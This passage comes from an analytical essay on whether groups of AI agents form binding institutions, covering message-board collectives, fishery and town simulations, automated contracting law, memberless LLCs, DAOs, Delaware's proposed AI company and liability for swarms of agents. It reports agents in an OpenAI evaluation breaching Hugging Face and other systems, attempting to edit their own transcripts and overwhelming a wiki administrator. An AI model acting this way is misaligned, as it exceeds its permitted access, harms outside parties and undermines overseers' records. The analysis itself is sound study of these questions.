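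Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, goes further and argues that the agents were a tribe rather than a swarm. A swarm, such as a flock of birds, needs only members that react to their neighbours, whereas a tribe has shared norms, ideals that justify sacrifice, and institutions that preserve its ways over time. He finds all three on the message board and says they emerged spontaneously.

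Morris is right that reacting to neighbours cannot explain a handover of notes or an appeal to precedent. But Brown's account of the training casts doubt on whether the agents organised themselves "spontaneously". The agents tried to alter their transcripts, but the investigators found no successful edit of past entries in the period they studied. This does not support Morris's claim that the agents rewrote the record to make their past look good. The agents were trying to pass a test, and rarely seemed concerned with what people would think of them.

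Even if training explains why the agents cooperated, they may still have had norms, since people also learn to cooperate from others and their norms are real. The similarity of the agents is a stronger reason to doubt that they were a society. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one model, and they had similar tasks and often worked on the same problem. This may be why they understood very short messages, and why the investigators saw no agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. Human institutions mostly manage conflicting interests, and this group had few such conflicts.

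The board is therefore best described as a working organisation with some norms of its own. It was more than useful coordination, because one agent kept to a HOLD while others ignored it. But it never had to keep order among agents that wanted different things, which is much of what a society's rules are for.

### Harm without rule

In the attack, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and read a limited amount of private data, according to Business Standard (2026). They also got into an account at another service and a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

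None of this gave the agents authority over people. They did not tell Hugging Face's employees to do anything or threaten them for refusing. HOLD and VETO were messages to other agents, and a Hugging Face employee who had never heard of them broke no rule by revoking the agents' access. Some agents asked for access to restricted datasets, and a few requests succeeded, but others went unanswered and the agents could not compel a reply.

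Agents can also wear a person down with extra work, without claiming any authority or setting a rule for that person to follow. On a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had begun using in May, they created about 400 pages a day while its administrator deleted about 100, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*.

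## What separates a simulated institution from a binding one

The fishery's laws bound every agent, but only inside the program. The rules of the July 2026 message board had no force, even though the board reached real computers. The table compares both with Emergence World and Moltbook on the factors that determine whether a group's rules can bind anyone.

| | Fishery | Emergence World | Moltbook | July 2026 collective |
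|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the decision procedure | The experimenter (majority vote) | The company that built the town (70% vote) | The site (upvotes and scores), though some agents declared governments of their own | The agents, who improvised HOLD and VETO |
| Who enforces the rules | The host's software, every round | The host's software for some rules, nobody for the bans on theft and violence | The site for its own rules, nobody on record for the agents' rules | Nobody |
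| What a rule-breaker loses | Its excess catch or, under some laws, its place in the game | Usually nothing, unless the others vote to punish it | Nothing on record | Nothing known beyond complaints |
| Who can overrule the group | The experimenter | The company, and in effect its hidden administrator | The site's operator, and each agent's owner | OpenAI |
| Whether those affected can leave | No, except by exile or starvation | No, except by dying | Yes, whenever the owner disconnects the agent | Agents could ignore the board, but Hugging Face had to lock them out |

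In all four cases, agents either did not devise the procedure or could not enforce its results. Enforcement was reliable only where the host's software did it. Where agents made up their own rules, breaking them had no recorded consequences.

A post reproduced in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) shows that a command has little effect without a penalty. On 31 January, an agent calling itself KingMolt declared itself the supreme ruler of Moltbook. It told the others to subscribe to its forum and upvote its throne, or be "swept into irrelevance". The throne was only first place on a leaderboard that the site ran. Some agents replied with generic congratulations, others with advertisements or recruitment messages for rival causes.

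### The host's position

An exile law in the fishery works because the same program keeps the list of members and carries out the law. Nobody has to remove the exiled agent, and it can't return to fish.

The same program limits what a law can do. According to the appendices of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a law cannot read or write files, can load only two software libraries, and must finish within a time limit. In the runs with a dictator, the program also prevents the dictator's exile. The agents did not vote for these limits and could not repeal them.

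Akkil and colleagues describe some votes in Emergence World as irreversible, such as a vote to delete an agent. The residents can't undo such a vote, but the company keeps the town's records in a database, so its engineers could presumably restore a deleted agent from a backup.

The owner of a Moltbook agent can overrule the other agents with even less effort. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes an instruction file that tells a cautious agent not to follow instructions in other agents' posts. If the model follows that one line, no constitution on the site can bind the agent. An agent also loses little by leaving the site. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that Moltbook's agents mainly work elsewhere, as personal assistants or coding tools, and compares them to programmers who visit a question-and-answer site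 alongside their jobs.

A host can use its power only if it notices what its agents are doing. OpenAI could have stopped the July agents at their first message, yet they carried on for days.

### Human institutions also need outside support

It may seem unfair to hold this dependence against the agents, because the housing cooperative depends on others too. It needs a bank to collect its 50 euros, electricity to open its gate, and a court to pursue a stubborn member. If an institution is not real because somebody else could shut it down, the cooperative's bylaws are not real either.

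This objection is right that a group's dependence on a host proves little by itself. Some human groups also have something close to a host. For example, players of an online game may form a guild with officers, dues and expulsions, and the game's publisher can delete it overnight. In North's terms, the guild is an organisation, and the rules its members enforce are still an institution while the guild lasts.

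The cooperative, however, relies on several bodies, and each can withdraw only its own support. The power company can cut off the electricity and the bank can freeze the account, but neither can amend the bylaws or make the members forget how they voted. The cooperative can also sue its bank or move to another one. A simulation's host holds all these powers at once, and the agents have nobody else to complain to. After a power cut, the cooperative's members still exist and still owe their fines, whereas a host that closes the program can remove the members, the records and the laws together. The difference is one of degree, since a cooperative under a dictator who could annul any vote would be closer to the agents' position.

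Outside support makes human rules legally binding. A member of the cooperative legally owes the fine because a court will order payment. The agents in the fishery have a host that applies their laws to them, but nobody applies those laws to people. If somebody did, the agents' reliance on that support would be no more of a defect than the cooperative's reliance on the courts.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for buildings in which groups of agents operate, helps explain what such support must include. It notes that penalties in electronic institutions, an older kind of software that applies rules to programs, matter only to agents that value what the institution controls. In the fishery, an agent values fish because of its instructions. Agents that ran a building might control the heating and the doors, which tenants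 value without being instructed to.

The agenda proposes having software check the agents' actions against a digital twin, a computer model of the building. But the model can be wrong, for example if a sensor has drifted. The agenda therefore treats the checking software as an institution that needs governing, and raises the questions of who would audit it and what people could do if it wrongly blocked something.

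### From exile on the lake to a court judgment

To see how outside support could be added one piece at a time, suppose five agents pass a law that exiles any member that catches more than seven fish in a round and transfers the exiled member's savings to the common treasury. The fishery's software lets laws do all of this. An agent called Kate catches nine fish, and the law exiles her and takes her 40 units of savings. This is an in-world rule, because nobody outside the program can spend the 40 units.

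If each unit stood for ten euros in a bank account belonging to the laboratory that runs the fishery, Kate's exile would move 400 euros from one line of the laboratory's books to another. The money would be real, but the laboratory would be as rich as before, and nobody else would gain or lose anything. If the treasury later paid a supplier, that payment would have an effect outside the laboratory, but the exile itself would not.

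Institutions formed by agents could plausibly involve real money. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* reproduces a Moltbook post in which an agent proposed a system for settling disputes between agents over services paid for but never delivered. The system would use USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one US dollar. The agent called it a complete legal system, but the post is not evidence that anyone used it.

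Next, suppose the 400 euros belong to Maria, who deposited them so that Kate could fish on her behalf. Kate's exile now costs a person 400 euros, so the law has its first *outside effect*. The law does not yet bind Maria in practice, because she can write to the laboratory, which can restore Kate and return the money within minutes. If the laboratory does this whenever an owner complains, owners have no reason to care what the agents enact.

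The owners may not have that remedy, either because the laboratory built the account so that payments cannot be reversed or because it tells everyone who complains that it respects the agents' vote. If Maria and the other owners then order their agents never to take more than seven fish, because they can't afford to lose their savings, the law is *binding in practice*. How strongly it binds each owner depends on what that owner has at stake. An owner with two euros in the account may ignore the law, and one who can withdraw everything tomorrow can leave.

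It also matters whether the laboratory is unable to reverse the vote or only unwilling. An unwilling laboratory may change its mind if enough customers complain. If the laboratory cannot reverse the payment, it could still compensate Maria from its own funds, but the agents' treasury would keep her money.

A law can also harm people without giving them a rule they can follow. In one of the fishery runs, the agents voted 3–2 for a law that would exile the newest members when the lake ran low. But all five had joined at the start, so the code would apparently have removed whoever came first in the program's list. If people's savings had been at stake, an owner could have lost hers, and changing her agent's behaviour would not have protected her.

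Finally, Maria sues and loses. The court finds that she validly agreed to accept the agents' votes when she opened the account. The law is now *legally binding* on her. The court has held Maria to her own promise without recognising the agents as a legislature, so the same reasoning would not apply to someone who had made no such promise.

The court could also have ordered the laboratory to repay her. The agents' law would then have no legal force, but it might still bind other owners in practice if suing cost them more than they stood to lose. These steps changed what people had at stake and what the laboratory and the court were willing or able to do, but not the agents, their vote or their code.

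### How well simulations represent people

The argument so far does not depend on whether simulated agents behave like people. Many other claims about agent societies do, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 found serious weaknesses in the evidence for those claims. The field has also grown quickly. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone, too many for methodological standards to keep up.

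One weakness is that small changes in wording can reverse a result. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets five points and the other gets nothing.

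The researchers gave the players instructions that described a strategic character, and varied how they presented that description without changing its meaning. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The largest gap in cooperation rates between any two of the three versions tested was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the players' memories were presented had a much smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2.

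Interaction between agents often magnified the difference. The same change of presentation moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies, and by 75 when two copies played each other. This may be because one player's defection gives the other a reason to defect in the next round. Two other models showed the same pattern, but with DeepSeek the difference shrank.

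These results make the comparison between towns in Emergence World harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues gave all four models the same instructions, but if models respond differently to the same presentation, the differences between towns may partly reflect how the researchers presented those instructions. The Grok town might have been calmer if they had arranged the same instructions differently. Rehm acknowledges that his results might also change with other ways of writing the prompts or storing memories, even though he used eight models and matched random seeds.

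Another weakness is the lack of comparison with real people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises studies that offer a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, or test only whether a simulated society looks human. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls validation a central bottleneck, because agents can interact plausibly even when the group as a whole doesn't behave like a real one. Some projects do make the comparison. AgentSociety, for example, checks its simulations against large surveys of people's attitudes and values.

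Neither Rehm nor Akkil and colleagues put people in the same situation as their agents. Akkil and colleagues also concede that their measures, such as votes and governance proposals, are imperfect stand-ins for the social concepts they are meant to represent.

A model may also recognise its situation and act out a familiar story. Overfished lakes and the Prisoner's Dilemma are textbook examples, so the models have probably read many accounts of how such situations turn out. Emergence World's instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to assert social dominance, next to a warning that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description limited its use to agents whose character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent that burns down a library after reading this may be playing a role the description suggested. Researchers could test this by describing the tool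 in neutral language and checking whether agents commit arson less often. They could also replace the fish with an unfamiliar resource while keeping the fishery's equation.

The absence of a behaviour from a simulation can also be misleading. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cites research suggesting that models cheat or cooperate realistically only when designers add features such as private channels. A simulated society may have no conspiracies only because its agents had no way to communicate privately.

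### Which conclusions survive these doubts

An earlier paper from Ye's team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), proposes that stronger claims should require more checking. Using a simulation to suggest an idea requires the least checking, using it to explain why something happens requires more, and using it to advise on policy requires the most. By this standard, Rehm's experiment cannot support a claim that fishing villages would do better if they voted on catch limits.

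Rehm's test gives better support to claims about AI agents, because the models in it don't stand in for anything else. A company that let the same models vote on its budget would be using what Rehm tested, although with different instructions and stakes.

Findings that held across many models deserve the most weight. Postponing the removal raised support for the exile law in seven of Rehm's eight models, and the note requiring due process lowered support for removing another agent in all eight. The size of the first effect varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal on all 60 of its ballots and approved the postponed one on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano voted against both on nearly every ballot. Many deployed agents will probably accept a harm more readily if it is postponed, but the results vary too much to predict a particular percentage.

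The models' sensitivity to presentation also applies to deployed agents. A company that relies on its agents' votes should ask the same question in several forms and distrust an answer that changes with the form.

Other conclusions are about the software, so they do not depend on how models think. The blind spot in the fishery's previews and the town hall's false record of Lux's arrival would mislead human voters as well as AI ones.

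The automatic enforcement in these simulations is harder to reproduce outside them. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch and no penalty. Bariach and Law expect agents from different companies to meet in similar conditions, with no equivalent of a harbourmaster. In a simulated fishery, the host's software could have confiscated the ten boats' catch. Agents that share no host would still need someone to enforce whatever law they passed.

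## How contracts and companies could carry agent decisions

Agents on different hosts have no common software that could enforce their rules, but the same court may have jurisdiction over their owners. Courts routinely enforce rules that private parties make, such as contracts, company agreements and the housing cooperative's bylaws. These rules mostly bind only people who agreed to them or joined the body that made them. For example, two neighbours cannot sign a contract that obliges a third to paint his fence.

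People also owe some duties they never accepted, such as the duty to compensate a stranger they injure by driving carelessly. But legislatures and courts create those duties, and a private group cannot add to them by voting. A vote among AI agents could therefore bind people through private law mainly if those people had agreed to accept it, as Maria did when she opened her account, or had joined an organisation that treats the vote as its own decision.

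### How software commits its user

An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, because it isn't a legal person, but it can make a contract for its user. In the United States, almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies that used them, even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the resulting terms.

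In the older legal sense, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else. A human agent who exceeds that authority may have to pay for the damage herself, but a program cannot. The official comments on the statute describe a program as its user's tool.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has drafted similar rules for international use. Its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The UN Information Service (2024) says it covers AI systems and transactions between machines. A 2005 convention had already recognised automated contracting, according to a United Nations document.

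Under article 5 of UNCITRAL's text, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever used the system to take it, and that person cannot disown it solely because the result was unexpected. An optional article 8 makes an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

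Courts have had to decide what a company "knows" when its software trades. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the trading firm B2C2 had given its program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 left few other offers, and trades went through at about that price. Quoine reversed them the next day and later argued that they were void because the buyers had been mistaken. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal disagreed. Because the programs had followed their instructions exactly, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and found that he had not been exploiting anyone's mistake.

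That approach suits programs that always give the same output for the same input. Someone who sets up a language model to negotiate knows far less about what it will accept. The trial judge in the same case expected the law to develop further for programs that could be said to have a mind of their own.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking, although the airline's policy did not allow this for completed travel. As the British Columbia tribunal summarised it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, not for breach of contract. The case therefore supports holding companies responsible for what their software tells customers, but it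 does not decide when a chatbot's promise becomes a contract. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal also do not bind other courts.

### Five purchasing agents and a cancellation fee

Suppose five bakeries share lorry loads of flour. Each uses an AI agent to order its portion, and the owners have agreed to deal with one another through these agents. After one bakery cancels late and leaves the other four paying for an emptier lorry, the agents discuss it and all five accept a rule that any bakery cancelling less than 48 hours before delivery must pay each of the others €50. No human reads the exchange. The bakeries' country has enacted the Model Law, including article 8.

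A month later, one of them, Elm Bakery, cancels the evening before a delivery. It owes the other four bakeries €50 each, €200 in total, and any of them can sue for its share. The agents owe and receive nothing. The flour mill never accepted the rule, so it can't collect the fee, and it owes no fee if it cancels the delivery itself. A sixth bakery that starts sharing the lorry neither owes nor can collect the fee until it agrees to the rule.

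Elm's owner could object that she had set up the agent to order flour, not to negotiate fees. Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", so this objection has some basis. The others would reply that arranging a shared delivery naturally includes settling who pays when someone drops out. Their case would be stronger if Elm's agent had accepted similar terms before and Elm had paid without complaint, and weaker if she had told them her agent could only place orders.

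She would have a stronger case if the agents had accidentally set the fee at €50,000. The other owners should realise that a small bakery would not expect to pay that for a late cancellation, so article 8 would probably prevent them from relying on the fee. Even without article 8, many legal systems refuse to enforce a fee far out of proportion to the interest it protects, or let a court reduce it. The Model Law leaves such rules in place.

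Some objections can come from outside the group. If the agents also agreed on a minimum price for bread, a competition authority could fine the five bakeries, and their consent would be no defence. If the agents decided that the mill must pay €500 for a late delivery, the mill could ignore them. It might still pay if the bakeries bought most of its flour, and the fee would then be binding in practice, though not in law.

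Suppose Elm's agent had voted against the fee and the other four had voted for it. Elm would owe nothing, because a contract does not bind someone who refused it. But if the five owners had earlier signed an agreement that a majority vote of their agents sets the delivery terms for everyone, Elm would owe €200 even though its agent voted against the fee.

With that founding agreement, the agents would have something like a small legislature whose decisions courts enforce. The arrangement would still depend on human consent, since the owners chose the procedure and could jointly end it. Each owner would need a clear way to leave, because a bakery with no right to withdraw might have to accept fees it could not have foreseen. A court could still find that a particular decision fell outside the agreement.

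### A company with no members

The bakeries' agreement binds existing parties, but forming a company creates a new one that can own property and make contracts in its own name. The American limited liability company, or LLC, is especially flexible. Its owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts, and they can use a private contract, the operating agreement, to decide how it operates.

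The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that this flexibility would let software run a company with nobody left inside it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a specified piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company.
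4. The founder leaves, and nobody replaces them.

The software determines the actions of a company that is already a legal person. It therefore gains most of the practical abilities of a legal person, such as buying a house or hiring a lawyer, without becoming one itself. The software does not have to be intelligent, as long as a court can verify what it decided. The operating agreement could therefore name a majority vote among five AI agents as the company's decision procedure.

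Such a company's contracts would bind both the company and the people who agree to them, but it could not impose rules on anyone else. Bayern emphasises that it would still be subject to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state.

The first three steps are fairly conventional, although a court might find an agreement to obey software too vague to enforce. The main dispute is over the fourth. Bayern reports that his critic Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. New York's statute, for example, defines one as an organisation "of one or more persons".

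Bayern replies that this definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute provides for periods without members. Virginia even lets people form an LLC before it has any members. These examples show that a company can lack members for a while. They are weaker evidence that legislatures meant to allow this permanently, since the laws mainly serve companies waiting for their first owner or replacing their last one.

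Under the uniform LLC act, a model that many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that an operating agreement can override. The act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change, and this one isn't on the list. He adds that dissolution only starts the winding up, and that the company still exists until this ends, sometimes for years. His reading fits the text well, but a court could decide that letting an agreement extend the 90 days indefinitely defeats the rule's purpose.

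The remaining objection is that judges would find the arrangement absurd. Bayern asks what they would do about it. In Bayern's example, a company run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover the arrangement and sue. Returning the house to the seller would be unfair, and it isn't clear what legal claim the neighbours have. This is a good argument against undoing past sales, but it doesn't show that a court would let the company continue. A judge could leave the sale alone and appoint someone to sell the house and close the company.

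Bayern also describes alternatives that avoid the fourth step. The founder can create two LLCs, make each the other's only member, and then leave both. Or a company can keep its members but make them powerless. In his example, 990 of 1,000 scattered members must agree to any change, and the founder pays 20 of them in advance to vote no, so at most 980 can vote in favour and no proposal can pass. A founder could also lie about who the members are, though this shows only that the law is hard to enforce.

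Bayern expects that if one state allowed such companies, others would accept them, because American courts normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

### Whether anyone has tried it

No court is known to have ruled on a memberless company run by software. The Innovation Attorney, in a commentary on recent Delaware legislation, likewise treats AI's role as a company's decision-maker as a question no court has yet decided. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI agent probably could not set up an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology.

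In May 2026, a developer claimed that his agent Manfred had formed a US LLC, obtained a federal tax number and opened a bank account without anyone telling it what to do next, according to a CoinDesk report relayed by Claw Times. US tax authorities require an application for such a number to name an individual as the responsible party, so a person was presumably behind the company. Even if Manfred did file the papers itself, that would not show that an agent can run a company with no members. A vendor page, Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, describes forming a company for each agent in about fifteen minutes, but the process still names a human or corporate owner and checks their identity.

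In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepts that Bayern's technique works but is alarmed by it. LoPucki argues that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime, because there would be nobody to imprison. An algorithm could also trade through a company without revealing that it was an algorithm. States would struggle to stop this because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a more lenient jurisdiction.

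Bayern and LoPucki agree more about what the law allows than about what should be done about it. Bayern thinks courts should respond to particular abuses, as they do with ordinary LLCs that hide the owners of expensive flats. LoPucki's point about prison is harder to answer this way, since fines and dissolution may be weak penalties for a company that nobody minds losing.

### DAOs, with and without a company

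A few legislatures have written laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run partly by code. A DAO's members usually vote with digital tokens, and smart contracts carry out the result. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as LLCs since 2021. A DAO's founding papers must state that it is a DAO, and its name must include a label such as "DAO LLC", according to a law firm's guide, Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021). The papers must also warn that members' rights and duties may differ from those in other LLCs. The original law let a DAO choose management by smart contract, provided that someone could update the code.

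In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern called the Wyoming law and a similar one in Vermont almost a safe harbour for his technique. That seems optimistic for Wyoming, because the state's general LLC rules, which Dilendorf also describes, still apply on points the DAO law doesn't cover, and they give the last member or their representative 90 days to arrange a replacement. A law clinic described in Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) has explored whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member. Its proposal assumes that the AI would first gain legal personhood.

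The Marshall Islands recognised DAOs in 2022, so a DAO can register as a company there too. The Institute for Autonomous Companies complains in an advocacy page, *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*, that none of these laws covers an organisation in which agents make every decision and no human is a member.

Members of an unregistered DAO can be worse off than members of a registered one. In 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. It delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. A federal court in California held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people who share a purpose but haven't formed a company. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close.

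The court entered judgment against the DAO, not individual token holders. But the regulator had argued that anyone who voted with tokens was a member and could be personally liable. The case ended by default, so the court never heard a full defence against that argument.

An investor who had lost money on Lido DAO's tokens sued the DAO and several investment firms, claiming that the DAO was a general partnership. In a general partnership, people run a business for profit together, whether or not they meant to form a partnership, and each partner can be liable for all its debts. In 2024, another federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed and let the case continue against three firms that had allegedly helped to run the DAO. The judge dismissed a fourth firm because the complaint did not show that it was involved enough. The judge decided only that the allegations were sufficient,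 not that the firms were partners.

Owners of AI agents could face the same problem. If the five bakers let their agents run a joint delivery business and shared its profits, a court might find the bakers to be partners. Each could then be liable for debts that another baker's agent ran up. Because the agents are not legal persons, they could not be partners, and the liability would fall on the bakers.

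### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, where many large American companies register, is considering a type of company designed to be managed by AI. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" with one member, who provides its capital, and an AI agent that manages its daily affairs. The company could own property, make contracts and sue. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they had given it too little capital or used it for fraud or a deliberate breach of the law.

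Delaware would allow these companies only inside a 30-month trial. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would require an applicant to be an existing Delaware organisation and to swear that it can shut the agent down. A committee could exempt the applicant from some regulations, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The agent would also have to check each planned action against built-in limits and keep a log, according to the law firm Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026).

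This is much more cautious than a memberless LLC, because a member still owns the company and a host has a duty to keep the off switch working. If the managing agent followed other agents' votes, their decisions could become the company's decisions, but the member and the state could still stop them.

| Arrangement | Who stands behind it | Who decides | Who pays its debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered DAO | Its token holders | Token votes | The DAO's funds, and possibly some members |
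| Wyoming DAO LLC | Its members | Members, with smart contracts | The company |
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Nobody, once the founder leaves | The software named in its agreement | The company |
| Delaware's proposed AI company | One member | An AI agent | The company, and the member in cases such as fraud |

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is coming anyway, and that without such a law it will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in this argument because, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out, one would oversee the trial and the other founded the company helping to build it. Fasken adds that Delaware earns about a third of its revenue from registered companies and is losing some of them to Texas and Nevada. LoPucki worried about this competition between states.

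Critics mainly object to the protection for owners. David Hoffman, a law professor quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, told Delaware's governor that it could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless conduct, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run…*. Jenkins (2026) reports that the legal scholar Ann Lipton questions whether the new company would protect its owners.

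How much victims can recover depends largely on how much capital the company must hold. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets causes $5 million in damage. If a court considered its capital adequate and the member had done nothing wrong, the victims would recover at most $1 million. They could try to recover the full $5 million if an ordinary company with more money had used the same agent directly. The draft still leaves the applicant liable for its own acts and omissions, so a victim could argue that the applicant was careless in setting up the agent.

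As of late November 2026, the bill was waiting for the state legislature to return in January.

### The dispute over legal status

Some scholars would go further and give certain AI systems rights or duties of their own. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They liken humans and a capable AI with its own goals to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side has reason to disable the other first. They argue that contracts and property would make long-term trade worth more to both sides than conflict. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds that a system with assets could pay fines, and might obey the law to avoid losing money or computing power.

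This requires an AI that keeps its goals and assets long enough to care about losing them. The essay itself concludes that today's large language models probably should not have personhood.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues separate duties from rights. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when users tell them to. The law could impose such duties on agents without letting them own anything. But an agent that owned nothing could not pay a penalty for breaking one, so the duties would have to be enforced mainly through the agent's design and penalties for the people responsible.

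State legislators have mostly moved against AI personhood. By September 2026, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had passed laws against it, and legislators in a total of twelve states had introduced bills since 2022, AI Frontiers reports. The votes were often lopsided. Tennessee's bill passed its House 93–2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and a bill in Oklahoma passed one chamber 94–2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of research on the bills, notes that many of them share nearly identical text.

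Supporters' reasons include the religious belief that only humans are made in God's image and the worry that companies would blame their software to avoid paying for harm. Air Canada's defence lends some support to the second worry. Opponents reply that courts can already hold companies responsible, and that legislatures can't settle by vote whether a machine could be conscious. Personhood would carry other risks. For example, a company could copy an AI thousands of times and might gain great political power if each copy had a right to vote.

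These laws have little effect on the bakeries' fee, because the contract is between the bakeries. AI Frontiers also notes that the laws passed so far do not address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. Some newer bills would affect this. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would deny AI "any form of legal personhood", and, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws*, Ohio's bill would bar AI from being a manager.

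Legal personhood would not give agents the power to make rules for others. Every adult human is a legal person, but that doesn't let them set a cancellation fee for a stranger's bakery. An agent with legal personhood could own the money at stake or be liable for it, but other people would still have to agree to its terms.

### When many agents cause harm together

When one agent does damage, a court can usually look first to the person or company that used it. American law is increasingly explicit about this. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that a California statute prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant must still show that the defendant's own agent contributed to the damage and, in most cases, that the defendant was careless.

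An essay in Social Europe argues that this approach fails for large groups of agents, because the law requires a chain from one actor's action to a harm, and the harm may instead result from thousands of interactions. The July attack on Hugging Face is a poor example of this difficulty because OpenAI ran all the agents, so a claimant could decide whom to sue without working out which agent did what.

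Liability is harder to assign when the agents have different owners. Suppose 100 people's agents all learn at the same moment that a campsite has released its summer places, and each agent sends 1,000 requests within an hour. The campsite's website can handle 40,000 requests an hour but receives 100,000, so it fails, and the campsite loses €50,000 in bookings. Without any one of the agents, the website would still have received 99,000 requests and failed. A court that holds a defendant liable only if the harm would not have happened without them would therefore find none of the 100 owners liable.

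Courts have ways to avoid this result. Some ask whether a defendant contributed substantially to the harm, even if it would have happened anyway. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove which of them hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter show that he had not caused the injury. The campsite differs in that everyone's requests contributed to the harm, but the case shows that courts can adapt their rules when the ordinary test would leave an innocent victim without compensation.

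A court would also have to divide the loss. If each owner owed only their own share, the campsite could claim €500 from each, but suing them may cost more than that, so the campsite could go unpaid. If the owners were jointly liable, the campsite could recover the whole €50,000 from one of them. This could ruin someone whose agent sent 1% of the requests, and who would then have to pursue the other 99 owners for their shares.

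An agreement among the agents might help the campsite's case, because the law often holds people jointly liable if they follow a common plan. A message such as "everyone send at noon" would be evidence of one. But the agents made the plan, and their owners may not have known about it. Contract law attributes an agent's acceptance to its user, but whether a secret plan among agents also counts as their owners' plan is much less settled.

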